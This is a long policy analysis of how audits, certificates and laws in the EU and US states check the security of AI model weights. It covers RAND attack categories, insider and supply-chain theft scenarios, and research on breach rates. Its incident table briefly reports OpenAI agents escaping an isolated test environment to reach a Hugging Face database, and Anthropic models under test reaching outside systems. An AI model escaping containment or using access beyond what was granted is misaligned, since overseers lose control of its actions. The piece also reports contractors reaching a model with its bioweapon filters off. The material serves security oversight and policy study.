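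Technical methods could also reduce how much an auditor needs to see. An AI system might summarise sensitive documents, leaving out the secret details. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a protected area of a chip, which hides the model from the tester and the test from the company. They have used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An auditor can check who is able to copy the weights without handling them, by using permission records and a dummy file.

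The companies' own remedies may make the audits worse. Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from observing the auditors' tests, because a company that knows the tests can prepare for them. They also see a benefit in auditors who work with several developers, compare their defences and spread good practice. Banning auditors from working for more than one developer at a time would limit this benefit, and few people have the necessary skills. Companies could instead have a separate security team check the auditors' devices for copied files, without telling the staff under review what the auditors looked at.

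## The case for audits required by law

Supporters of legal requirements argue that a company free to choose its own standard, auditor and disclosures will protect its model weights less than the public would want, because other people bear much of the harm from a theft. They would expect omissions like the one in OpenAI's agreements with its assessors, which don't cover theft of the weights.

### Why a company might spend too little

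A developer whose weights are stolen loses part of its lead over competitors, but it usually does not bear the losses from a cyberattack that the thief later carries out with the model. Suppose a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points, and that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The measure is then worth $200 million a year to society but only $20 million to the company, so a company that considered only its own losses would reject it. These figures are invented, but a similar gap exists whenever outsiders bear a large share of the loss.

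Companies still have good reason to guard model weights, which are expensive to produce, so the argument implies too little security rather than none. Customers are unlikely to demand more, since a thief can take the weights without touching customer data. A company also has little reason to pay for a demanding audit that might uncover expensive faults, and even less reason to publish the result.

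In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) makes a similar case for independent testing of AI models. She points out that drug companies run clinical trials under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration, while AI companies largely decide for themselves whether their systems are safe. She also notes that most of the researchers able to evaluate leading models work for the companies that build them. Training auditors would take much longer than passing a law that requires audits.

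An audit law closes the gap in the example only if it leads the company to spend more on security than it otherwise would. Legislators could set a minimum level of security or make weak security so visible that the company loses customers or investors because of it. If the auditor only has to confirm that the company follows its own policy, the company can still choose a policy that is cheap to follow.

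### Six laws compared

The table covers the European Union's AI Act and five American state laws. In California and Illinois, a "large frontier developer" is a company with yearly revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's law uses nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

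| Law | Who is covered | Security of weights | Outside audit | Who sees it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Adequate protection; under the Code, a goal that names the attackers | Regular security reviews under the Code, which is optional | The Commission's AI Office, where reports are available | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
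| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Not required | No audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek state designation | No rule | Not required | The state sees the auditors' methods | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law on AI | No rule | Not required, but auditors must register | The audited company | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | January 2029 |
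| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much as in SB 53 | Not required | No audit | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations (accounts differ) | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same wording as SB 53 | Every year | The state and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration January 2027; audits January 2028 |

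None of these laws requires a particular security level on RAND's scale.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that house them, but it gives little detail on how to protect a model. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides that detail. Companies can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

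A company that follows the Code must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the goal as a way to judge whether the company's security measures are adequate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists several measures against insider threats: checking the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, training staff to recognise insider threats, isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and looking for tampering in the training data.

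The Code also provides for regular security reviews by independent outsiders. A reviewer would first check whether the company's defences would stop the attackers it named. The company should also keep an internal register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The reviewer could search for copies missing from the register, which is the best way to find a forgotten backup.

A SOC 2 report would help with part of this review, such as checking how the company grants and removes access. It would not be enough on its own unless the company had included the weight servers in the scope and the auditor had tested the controls against the named attackers, neither of which the SOC 2 criteria require.

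The company still chooses the Security Goal, so it could name only weak attackers. The Commission can object that this protection is inadequate. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order a recall since 2 August 2026. It can also impose fines, which could reach €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Under the Code, companies should also give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from the outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. European officials may therefore be able to read evidence that the public cannot see on a trust portal.

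### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Developers must therefore address insiders as well as outside hackers, but they decide how strong the protection should be.

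The law does not require an auditor to check the framework. California's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If a developer published a rule that two people must approve any access to its weights, but one administrator could bypass the rule, the state might have a case. However, someone would first have to discover and report the problem. The law protects whistleblowers among the staff responsible for the most serious safety risks, so a security engineer might be the most likely person to report it.

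The word "unreleased" could also cause disputes, because legislators did not define it. Customers can use a model like ChatGPT's over the internet while its weights remain secret. The natural reading is that those weights are unreleased, so the rule covers them. But a company that took the word to mean models not yet on sale could leave its most widely used models out of that part of the framework.

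Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, bodily injury, or another harm on the list, such as a catastrophe. If a foreign state stole a leading model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft to California's emergency office. Illinois uses the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, would not apply to such a theft.

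New York's legislators passed an audit requirement as part of the RAISE Act. They removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department already sets cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, so it has the experience to make the duty on model weights more precise.

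Law firms report different figures for New York's fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which covers the later amendments, gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

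California added two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors instead of developers. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law to register first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor's report must state what the audit left out and where the auditor lacked access or evidence. An auditor who never saw the training cluster would have to say so if the cluster was in scope. But the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

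Under AB 1405, accountants who follow the professional rules of the AICPA, the body behind SOC 2, automatically meet the law's standards of independence. Their reports also meet its requirements if they cover the subjects the law requires. Accounting firms could therefore sell these audits using methods they already know. An ordinary SOC 2 report on ChatGPT's business editions would not qualify unless it examined controls that OpenAI needs to comply with state law.

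The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Officials may consider lapses in an auditor's cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend it, which gives some protection against attackers who target the auditor. Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations. Their incentive to do so is that, if sued over harm from their AI, they can point to an audit that met the state's standards, though a court need not treat it as decisive.

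SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the two new laws set rules for a service that developers in California don't have to buy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws prepare for later requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It was then the only American AI law that required an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the technology industry lobbied fiercely against it, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is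 based.

From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety and may read everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require confidentiality, have the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking.

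The auditor then judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures from it and assesses the company's internal controls. For weights, the auditor compares the published security practices with what the company does. If the company states in its framework that staff can reach the weights only through software that prevents copying, the auditor could try to copy a dummy file. A promise of only "appropriate access controls" gives the auditor much less to test. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the promised controls would stop a criminal group or a foreign state.

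A SOC 2 report would not meet Illinois's audit requirement, because the required audit covers all ten subjects of the framework, from thresholds for dangerous abilities to the company's internal use of its models. An auditor could still use SOC 2 evidence for the part on model weights if the SOC 2 report covered the relevant servers. The same firm could perhaps carry out both audits if it had the required experts.

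Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. If the company removed a passage on weight security, readers would at least learn that it had done so and why, which is more than OpenAI's trust portal reveals about its SOC 2 report.

Officials may see little more than the public does. The company sends them the redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if they request the report. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to hold some of them. But the law gives officials no clear right to demand one.

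The fines are small. A company that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimated a single AAL-2 audit would cost. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of yearly revenue. A lawsuit by the state, and the publicity around it, would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

Federal law could eventually replace parts of this system. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law it has designated as equivalent, but only if that law also requires independent audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. Hatheway notes, however, that the White House issued an executive order in December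 2025 to combat state rules.

### Promises to the White House, and FedRAMP

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro. A company could keep that promise by having its models' behaviour reviewed, while postponing any review of how well it protects the model weights.

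The federal government also tests models through CAISI. By May 2026, it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway objects that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI describes itself as the industry's main contact in government, an awkward role for an independent examiner.

FedRAMP is stricter because federal agencies generally need its authorisation before putting government data on a cloud service. The government, not the company, chooses the controls from NIST's catalogue. An accredited assessor, usually paid by the company, tests the service. Officials then read the full results and decide whether to authorise the service, and the company keeps reporting new vulnerabilities afterwards. OpenAI has been through this process for its government editions.

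FedRAMP is a good template for an official audit of weights, but its purpose is to protect the government's data, so the number of controls it requires depends on how much harm a breach of that data would do. If agencies used a model only for routine letters, FedRAMP assessors could apply a fairly light set of controls even if a foreign state would pay billions for the weights. They would examine the servers that run the government edition, but would have no reason to visit a separate training cluster or look for a researcher's old copy of the weights.

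### Objections to audit laws

A list of controls fixed in a statute could be out of date before its first review. The Future of Life Institute has recommended regular reviews of the European Code, for example every two years. If AI systems' capabilities on benchmark tasks keep doubling every four months, as in the British estimate cited earlier, they will grow 64-fold between two such reviews.

The American laws avoid this problem by letting each company write its own framework and requiring it to review the framework every year, but this also lets a company set itself a low standard. The European approach seems better on this point, since a company can change its controls as attackers improve while the Commission judges whether they are still adequate. The European approach depends on officials who know enough about security to judge this and are willing to challenge a large company.

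Critics also fear that audits will become form-filling, and the Illinois law gives them some grounds. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. An auditor could accurately confirm that the developer kept a vague promise and still tell the public almost nothing. Auditors can verify only what a company has committed to, which limits the move from transparency to verification that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees in the law. Publication may reduce this problem, because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. Nobody will know how well this works until the first audit reports appear, in 2028 at the earliest.

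The cost to small developers is a weaker objection to the state laws. A company with less than $500 million in revenue needs no audit in Illinois. For a company just above that limit, an AAL-1 audit at the top of the estimated range would cost $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will pass the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so many more companies may face the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the security duty has no revenue threshold.

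Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, because a thief can do as much harm with a dangerous model from a small developer as with one from a large one. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need more laws.

At a hearing on AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal's summary, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work. She warned that a register of auditors without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill at the same hearing. He said that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence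 in AI.

The comparison with financial audits supports Bennett as well, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. For model weights, the closest equivalents are RAND's 262 controls and the SL5 draft, and no law in the table requires either. California has tried to address this by giving officials until 2028 to develop criteria with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors will pay registration fees towards the cost and probably pass them on to the companies they audit.

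## Whether the audits cover model weights

The first audits under Illinois's law are not due until 2028. Until then, outsiders who want to know whether anyone independent has examined how companies protect model weights have to start with the certificates those companies already hold. The evidence these provide about weights depends on whether they cover only commercial products, the infrastructure that runs them, or also the research and training systems where unreleased weights are stored.

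### What the scope statements name

OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate applies to security management for "OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise, and ChatGPT Edu services", according to OpenAI's portal. These commercial products can't run without model weights, so the servers that run them must hold at least one copy of each model they offer. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page comes closer to mentioning those servers. It says an auditor evaluated "the infrastructure supporting API and ChatGPT Enterprise" and several other business editions, which most naturally includes the inference servers. It is unclear whether the auditor checked who could copy the weights on those servers or only how the servers handle customers' data.

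OpenAI uses its broadest wording for ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. It applies the standard to its "consumer and business AI products and models". That wording could include models still in development, but a certifier can check how a company assigns responsibility for a model without checking who can copy its weights.

None of these statements mentions a training cluster or a research environment. OpenAI explains that a blank in its compliance table means "not in scope or not applicable", but the table has rows only for products, so a reader can't conclude that auditors left out research and training. The restricted SOC 2 report should show whether the audit covered them, but customers who read it are not allowed to publish the answer.

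OpenAI also tells business customers that independent outsiders regularly audit its infrastructure, "including red team and adversarial assessments". If one of those teams tried to copy the weights, its report would be better evidence than any certificate. OpenAI does not say there what the teams tried to do.

Anthropic says its list of credentials is "about our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API". It does not mention the infrastructure beneath those products or its research and training systems. The Cloud Security Alliance registry's description of Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate covers only the purpose of the standard. Readers need the certificates themselves to find the exact scope. Only the restricted SOC 2 report would show whether the auditor tested any of the ten controls on model weights listed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

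Google publishes the most detail. A Google Cloud table from July 2026 lists well over a hundred services and marks which certificates and reports apply to each. It includes AI products such as Gemini Enterprise and the Gemini app, and the infrastructure that Google rents out, such as Compute Engine, Cloud Storage, and the system that manages customers' access rights. It has no row for Google's own AI research or for training Gemini.

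Google also leaves the table's penetration testing column blank for "Generative AI on Vertex AI" but ticks it for the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's new name for the Vertex AI Platform. The blank may therefore reflect how Google divides up its products, so it is weak evidence that nobody tested the service.

An older certificate covers the infrastructure beneath Google's products. EY CertifyPoint (2024) certified the company's "Common Infrastructure and Supporting Systems for selected production infrastructure" at more than 100 data centres and many offices, with all 93 of ISO 27001's reference controls in scope. "Production" normally means systems that run live services, and "selected" means that a listed data centre could also contain equipment outside the scope. A training cluster in one of these buildings might therefore be in or out of scope. The certificate expired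 in May 2024, so Google's current wording may differ.

An audit of Google's cloud is also weak evidence that another developer's weights stored there are secure. If Anthropic, a Google Cloud customer, kept weights in Google's Cloud Storage, Google's auditors would have examined Google's part of the service, but Anthropic would decide which of its employees could access the weights. Checking those permissions would require an audit of Anthropic.

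### Nine kinds of attack

An audit with the weights in scope also needs to examine how someone might steal them. The table shows how far three common checks cover RAND's nine categories of attack, assuming the weights are in scope. "Tested" means the check normally examines the main defences against ordinary attacks of that kind. "Touched on" means it examines related safeguards but leaves out an important part of the attack. The marks are judgements based on the published criteria and usual practice, and a particular audit could go further.

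| RAND's category | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | Typical penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Tested: auditors sample security updates and scans for known flaws | Tested: certifiers review how the company finds and fixes flaws | Tested: testers exploit the flaws they find, though rarely ones unknown to the vendor |
| Abusing credentials | Tested: auditors check login rules and whether leavers lose access | Tested: certifiers sample the same kinds of record | Touched on: testers try weak passwords, but often may not trick staff |
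| Breaking the access control system | Touched on: auditors check its settings, but don't attack it | Touched on: the same limit applies | Tested: testers try to bypass logins and raise their own permissions |
| Going around the main defences | Touched on: auditors see only copies on the company's lists | Touched on: the company must keep an inventory, which may be incomplete | Touched on: testers look for side routes, but only on agreed systems |
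| Attacks specific to AI | Not tested: the criteria are the same for any online service | Not tested: none of the 93 reference controls is specific to AI | Not tested: companies usually treat this as a separate exercise |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Touched on: auditors check encryption, but not electromagnetic emissions | Touched on: the reference controls include encryption and the protection of cables | Not tested: it takes special equipment and access |
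| Physical intrusion | Touched on: auditors check badges and visitor records, but often leave the data centre to the supplier's auditor | Touched on: the same limit often applies | Not tested: testers usually work over a network |
| Supply chain | Touched on: auditors check how the company reviews vendors, but don't take equipment apart | Touched on: certifiers review supplier rules and contracts | Touched on: testers may find known flaws in outside software, but not hidden ones |
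| Human intelligence | Touched on: auditors sample background checks and training | Touched on: certifiers do the same | Not tested: nobody offers an employee a bribe |

A SOC 2 report and an annual penetration test give a company a proper check in three categories that are common routes into any business: unauthorised code, credentials and access control. They provide less evidence about other categories, where an attacker usually needs more money, more time or an insider.

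The ISO 27001 column applies only to companies that have not left out the relevant reference controls. OpenAI's statement of applicability is public, so anyone can check whether the company applies the controls on staff screening and preventing data leaks. The statement doesn't show whether either control covers the weights.

### A stolen password

Suppose a criminal buys an engineer's password from someone who stole it in an unrelated break-in. The criminal would first have to get past a second login step, and a SOC 2 auditor would normally check that the company requires one. If the engineers use the same login system to reach the weights, the auditor has tested a control that would probably stop the criminal.

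The criminal might still get in by persuading the engineer to approve the login, and could then do whatever the engineer's permissions allow. The auditor would have checked, for a sample of staff, whether a manager had approved their access, but an approved engineer can still have permission to copy the whole weights file. RAND observed in 2024 that most work with weights doesn't need copying, so a company can let staff run or adjust a model through software that doesn't let them copy the file. The SOC 2 criteria don't require such software, so an auditor would test it only if the company had listed it among its controls.

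A company could give penetration testers an ordinary engineer's account and ask them to steal a dummy weight file. This would take days rather than months, and the result would be easy to understand. But if the agreed targets were only the public website and the API, the testers would never reach the file.

A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence of protection against this criminal if researchers reach the weights through the company's main login system. If they use separate accounts on a training cluster outside the audit's scope, the auditor has not tested even the first obstacle the criminal would face.

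### A recruited employee and a tampered server

A foreign intelligence service can get past login controls by recruiting someone who already has access. Suppose it pays an engineer who joined the company three years ago with a clean record. The auditor checks the engineer's file and finds that the company did a background check before hiring, as its policy requires. The engineer uses a real password and security key, a colleague approves the access request because it looks like normal work, and the system records everything.

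The auditor could sample this request and pass it, because every control worked as designed. Stopping the theft depends on safeguards that the SOC 2 criteria leave to the company's discretion, such as a limit on how much data one person can send out, or an analyst who asks why an engineer is reading the whole file.

The same service might instead tamper with a server before it reaches the data centre. The auditor would ask whether the company had assessed the supplier, and the company could produce a completed questionnaire and the supplier's own SOC 2 report, neither of which would reveal an altered chip. Penetration testers would probably miss it too, because they attack the software from outside and the chip might do nothing until it received a signal.

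*Picking AI's brain*, a guide to RAND's categories by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions the disposal of electronic waste as another way to get at systems that hold weights. A normal audit is more useful here, because the SOC 2 criteria cover the disposal of equipment and an auditor can compare a list of retired drives with the records of their destruction.

### How far shared controls reach

Defenders of certificates can argue that the wording of the scope matters less than it seems, because a company rarely builds separate security for each product. Engineers may reach customer data and weights through the same identity system, one team may monitor both sets of logs, and the company probably screens all new employees the same way. If so, an auditor who tests these controls for ChatGPT Enterprise also tests much of what protects the weights.

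RAND's 2026 report on protecting research techniques lends this argument some support. RAND found that the measures at its lower security levels closely match industry best practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". Defenders can add that basic controls also hinder states, since even a state with a large budget would rather use a stolen password than recruit a spy. Blocking the easier methods forces the state to use slower and riskier ones.

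This argument is strongest for released models, because their weights have to sit on the servers that run the audited products. It is weaker for unreleased models, because a training cluster may have its own accounts and logs and may belong to a different cloud company. Staff checks probably apply across the whole company, but confirming that alerts work on a customer database does not show whether a research server sends any logs.

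Critics reply that the company chooses which systems an audit covers and has ordinary business reasons to include few of them. Each extra system makes the audit longer and more expensive, and customers mostly ask about their own data, so managers could leave out a training cluster without wanting to hide anything.

Critics also object that the criteria don't cover the hardest attacks. RAND included each of these attacks in its list only if it found public evidence that someone had carried it out in the real world, several experts testified to real cases, or most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge.

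The critics' best evidence comes from the measures that RAND said in 2024 developers should adopt urgently. These included keeping copies of the weights on fewer systems, running programmes against insider threats, hiring outside red teams and using software that makes copying harder. RAND said that none was widely implemented, though all were feasible within a year. OpenAI was already advertising SOC 2 compliance for its API by then, so a developer could evidently meet the standard while most of the industry lacked these protections, which the SOC 2 criteria still don't require.

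The defenders are more convincing about the criminal with a stolen password, at least for released models. But an auditor could do everything the criteria require and still not detect the recruited employee or the tampered server, so the critics are more convincing about those threats.

### What would settle it

A company could resolve much of this dispute by publishing a scope statement that names the systems that store weights, the clusters that train models, and the tools through which employees use models internally. The company should also state whether unreleased models are included and list any exceptions by type. Readers would then not have to guess the scope from product names.

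Stating that an audit covers weight storage would not necessarily help attackers much. EY CertifyPoint published the cities of Google's data centres, and Schellman's certificate for the software company OneTrust names the departments in scope, including Research & Development. An intelligence service would learn more from either of these than from a statement that weight storage is in scope.

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) tells auditors to collect a developer's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure are within audit scope". It also tells them to get a complete list of the models the developer created or changed during the audit period and compare it with the records of training runs. This could reveal a model missing from the list, though perhaps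 not an extra copy of a listed one. Auditors are also told to check that weights and saved training checkpoints are digitally signed, which protects against tampering but would not stop a thief from copying them.

The auditor's opinion would also have to name the attackers considered. SOC 2 already allows this. If OpenAI promised its customers that it would protect its weights against criminal groups and its own employees, and put the weights in scope, the auditor would have to decide whether the controls were good enough to keep that promise. The company could also ask the auditor to test RAND's SL3 controls in the same examination, since the AICPA lets auditors add criteria from other frameworks. Customers and officials would know not to rely on the opinion for protection against foreign states if it excluded them.

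## What break-ins and leaks say about the audits

If certification makes companies harder to break into, certified companies should suffer fewer break-ins than similar companies without certificates. Few researchers have tested this, and there seems to be no published comparison for AI companies. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, British organisations and Israeli firms.

### Research on certificates and breaches

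Studies of ISO 27001 have mostly looked at why companies adopt the standard and how investors react. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, describe the results as mixed. Two studies, of 32 and 25 certified companies, found no benefit to share prices, while a third, of 111 certification announcements, found that prices rose. Even a clear rise would show only that investors expected fewer breaches.

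There is even less research on SOC 2. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, collected data by hand on S&P 500 companies. He found that 29% had some kind of SOC audit, and that these audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees. He studied who buys the audits and what they cost, but not whether the buyers had fewer breaches. Most of the companies didn't list their audit status online, which makes such a comparison difficult.

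Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies could also overstate or understate how well certificates work. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have fewer breaches even without one, which makes certificates look more effective than they are. But companies that have just had a break-in, or that hold unusually valuable data, also have more reason to get certified, which has the opposite effect.

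The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies five groups of basic technical controls, illustrates the first problem. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), certified organisations are 92% less likely than others to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the insurance included with the certificate. A UK minister cited it in a speech as proof that the scheme works.

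Some of the 92% difference may reflect the kind of organisation that applies for certification. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. On a ten-point scale, holders rated their concern about attacks at 5.8, while the other organisations rated theirs at 3.7. Holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. The 92% figure can't be applied to attacks by criminal groups or states, because the scheme is designed to stop common attacks from the internet, often by people with little expertise.

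HITRUST, an American certifier, makes an even larger claim. According to its *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of the environments it certified reported no breach in 2025, while surveys found that at least 40% of companies had suffered one. But an environment may be a single system, whereas the surveys asked about whole companies. One of the surveys, a British one that put the figure at 43%, counted attacks as well as breaches. A company could have a breach in its email system and still count as a success for HITRUST if the certificate covered only its patient database.

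Research on American hospitals handles the selection problem better. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that had formally declared they met a federal standard for electronic health records. They matched these with similar hospitals that had not and compared how breaches changed in each group. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between declaring and malicious breaches by insiders, whom SL3 is meant to stop.

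*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance improved security only where security operations were immature. If AI companies are similar, a start-up would gain more from its first audit than OpenAI would from another yearly audit.

The best estimates of how well security measures work are for controls rather than certificates. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed an official survey that Israeli firms were legally required to answer. They used the 993 firms that knew of a government directive on cyber defence. At first, firms with more controls appeared to have more incidents, probably because many had added controls after an attack or were attractive targets.

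To separate cause from effect, Gandal and colleagues compared firms that had fully implemented the directive with those that had not. The directive dated from 2017, so firms had time to act on it before the period the survey covered. This comparison reversed the result. For large firms that used cloud services and sold online, adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor login and prompt updates, cut the estimated yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

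This method assumes that implementing the directive reduced incidents only through the controls in the survey. A firm that takes the directive seriously may also monitor its network more closely, and the estimated effect of the controls would then include the benefit of that monitoring. Firms that had fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 of the 20 controls and the others 14.7, so a modest difference in monitoring could distort the estimate considerably. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a firm's security team had to handle.

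Given these results, audits plausibly reduce ordinary break-ins when they lead a company to adopt basic controls it lacked. None of the studies measured protection against a state trying to steal one particular file.

### Incidents at certified AI companies

Because there are so few AI companies to compare, individual incidents are more informative. The table lists five incidents and the credentials each company is known to have held around that time.

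| Incident | Route | What the intruder obtained | Credentials | Could an audit have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Not public | Employees' discussions of new AI technology | SOC 2 for the API, listed by July 2023 | Only if it covered staff systems |
| Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier, November 2025 | Break-in at the supplier | Names, email addresses and account details of API users | SOC 2 Type 2 | Not the break-in, but perhaps the unnecessary sharing of data |
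| Anthropic's contractors, spring 2026 | Flaw in a data collection platform | An API key that gave access to several models | ISO 42001; SOC 2, listed by June | Yes, with a penetration test of the platform |
| Anthropic's models under test, disclosed July 2026 | Internet access left open by mistake | Access to real computer systems outside the test | ISO 42001 and SOC 2 | Yes, with checks at the outside tester |
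| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Escape from an isolated test environment | Access to a Hugging Face database | SOC 2 Type 2 to 30 June; ISO 27001 | Probably not the flaw itself |

The New York Times reported the 2023 intrusion in July 2024. The intruder read a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no customer data and executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

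The intruder got know-how rather than model weights. OpenAI's audit at the time covered the API, so the auditor would have had no reason to examine a staff forum unless the forum shared a login system with the API. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the audit was poor, though it strongly suggests that a company can get a clean report on one product and still be broken into elsewhere.

Mixpanel analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API. In the Mixpanel leak, the attacker exported some of Mixpanel's data but never entered OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said the data did not include conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The leak fell within the period covered by OpenAI's current SOC 2 report, so the auditor's tests should cover how OpenAI reviewed its suppliers at the time. Such a review would probably not have revealed that someone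 was about to break into Mixpanel.

But an auditor could have asked why an analytics firm needed customers' names and email addresses. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers privacy, and the privacy criteria deal with how much personal information a company collects and shares. Removing the names before sending the data would have made the leak much less useful for fraudulent emails.

The contractor incident came closer to Anthropic's models. Contractors at outside data-labelling firms, who write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the key worked for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the incident from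 an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It disclosed the incident in its August risk report and said that nobody had breached its core networks or taken model weights or customer data.

Anthropic could cancel the key, and the contractors could not use it to copy the model. But the incident shows how a person with modest access can reach a powerful model through a system that nobody regards as part of its defences. Penetration testers could have looked for the flaw if the platform had been in their scope. Anthropic's public list of credentials refers to commercial products, so its audits may well not have covered the platform.

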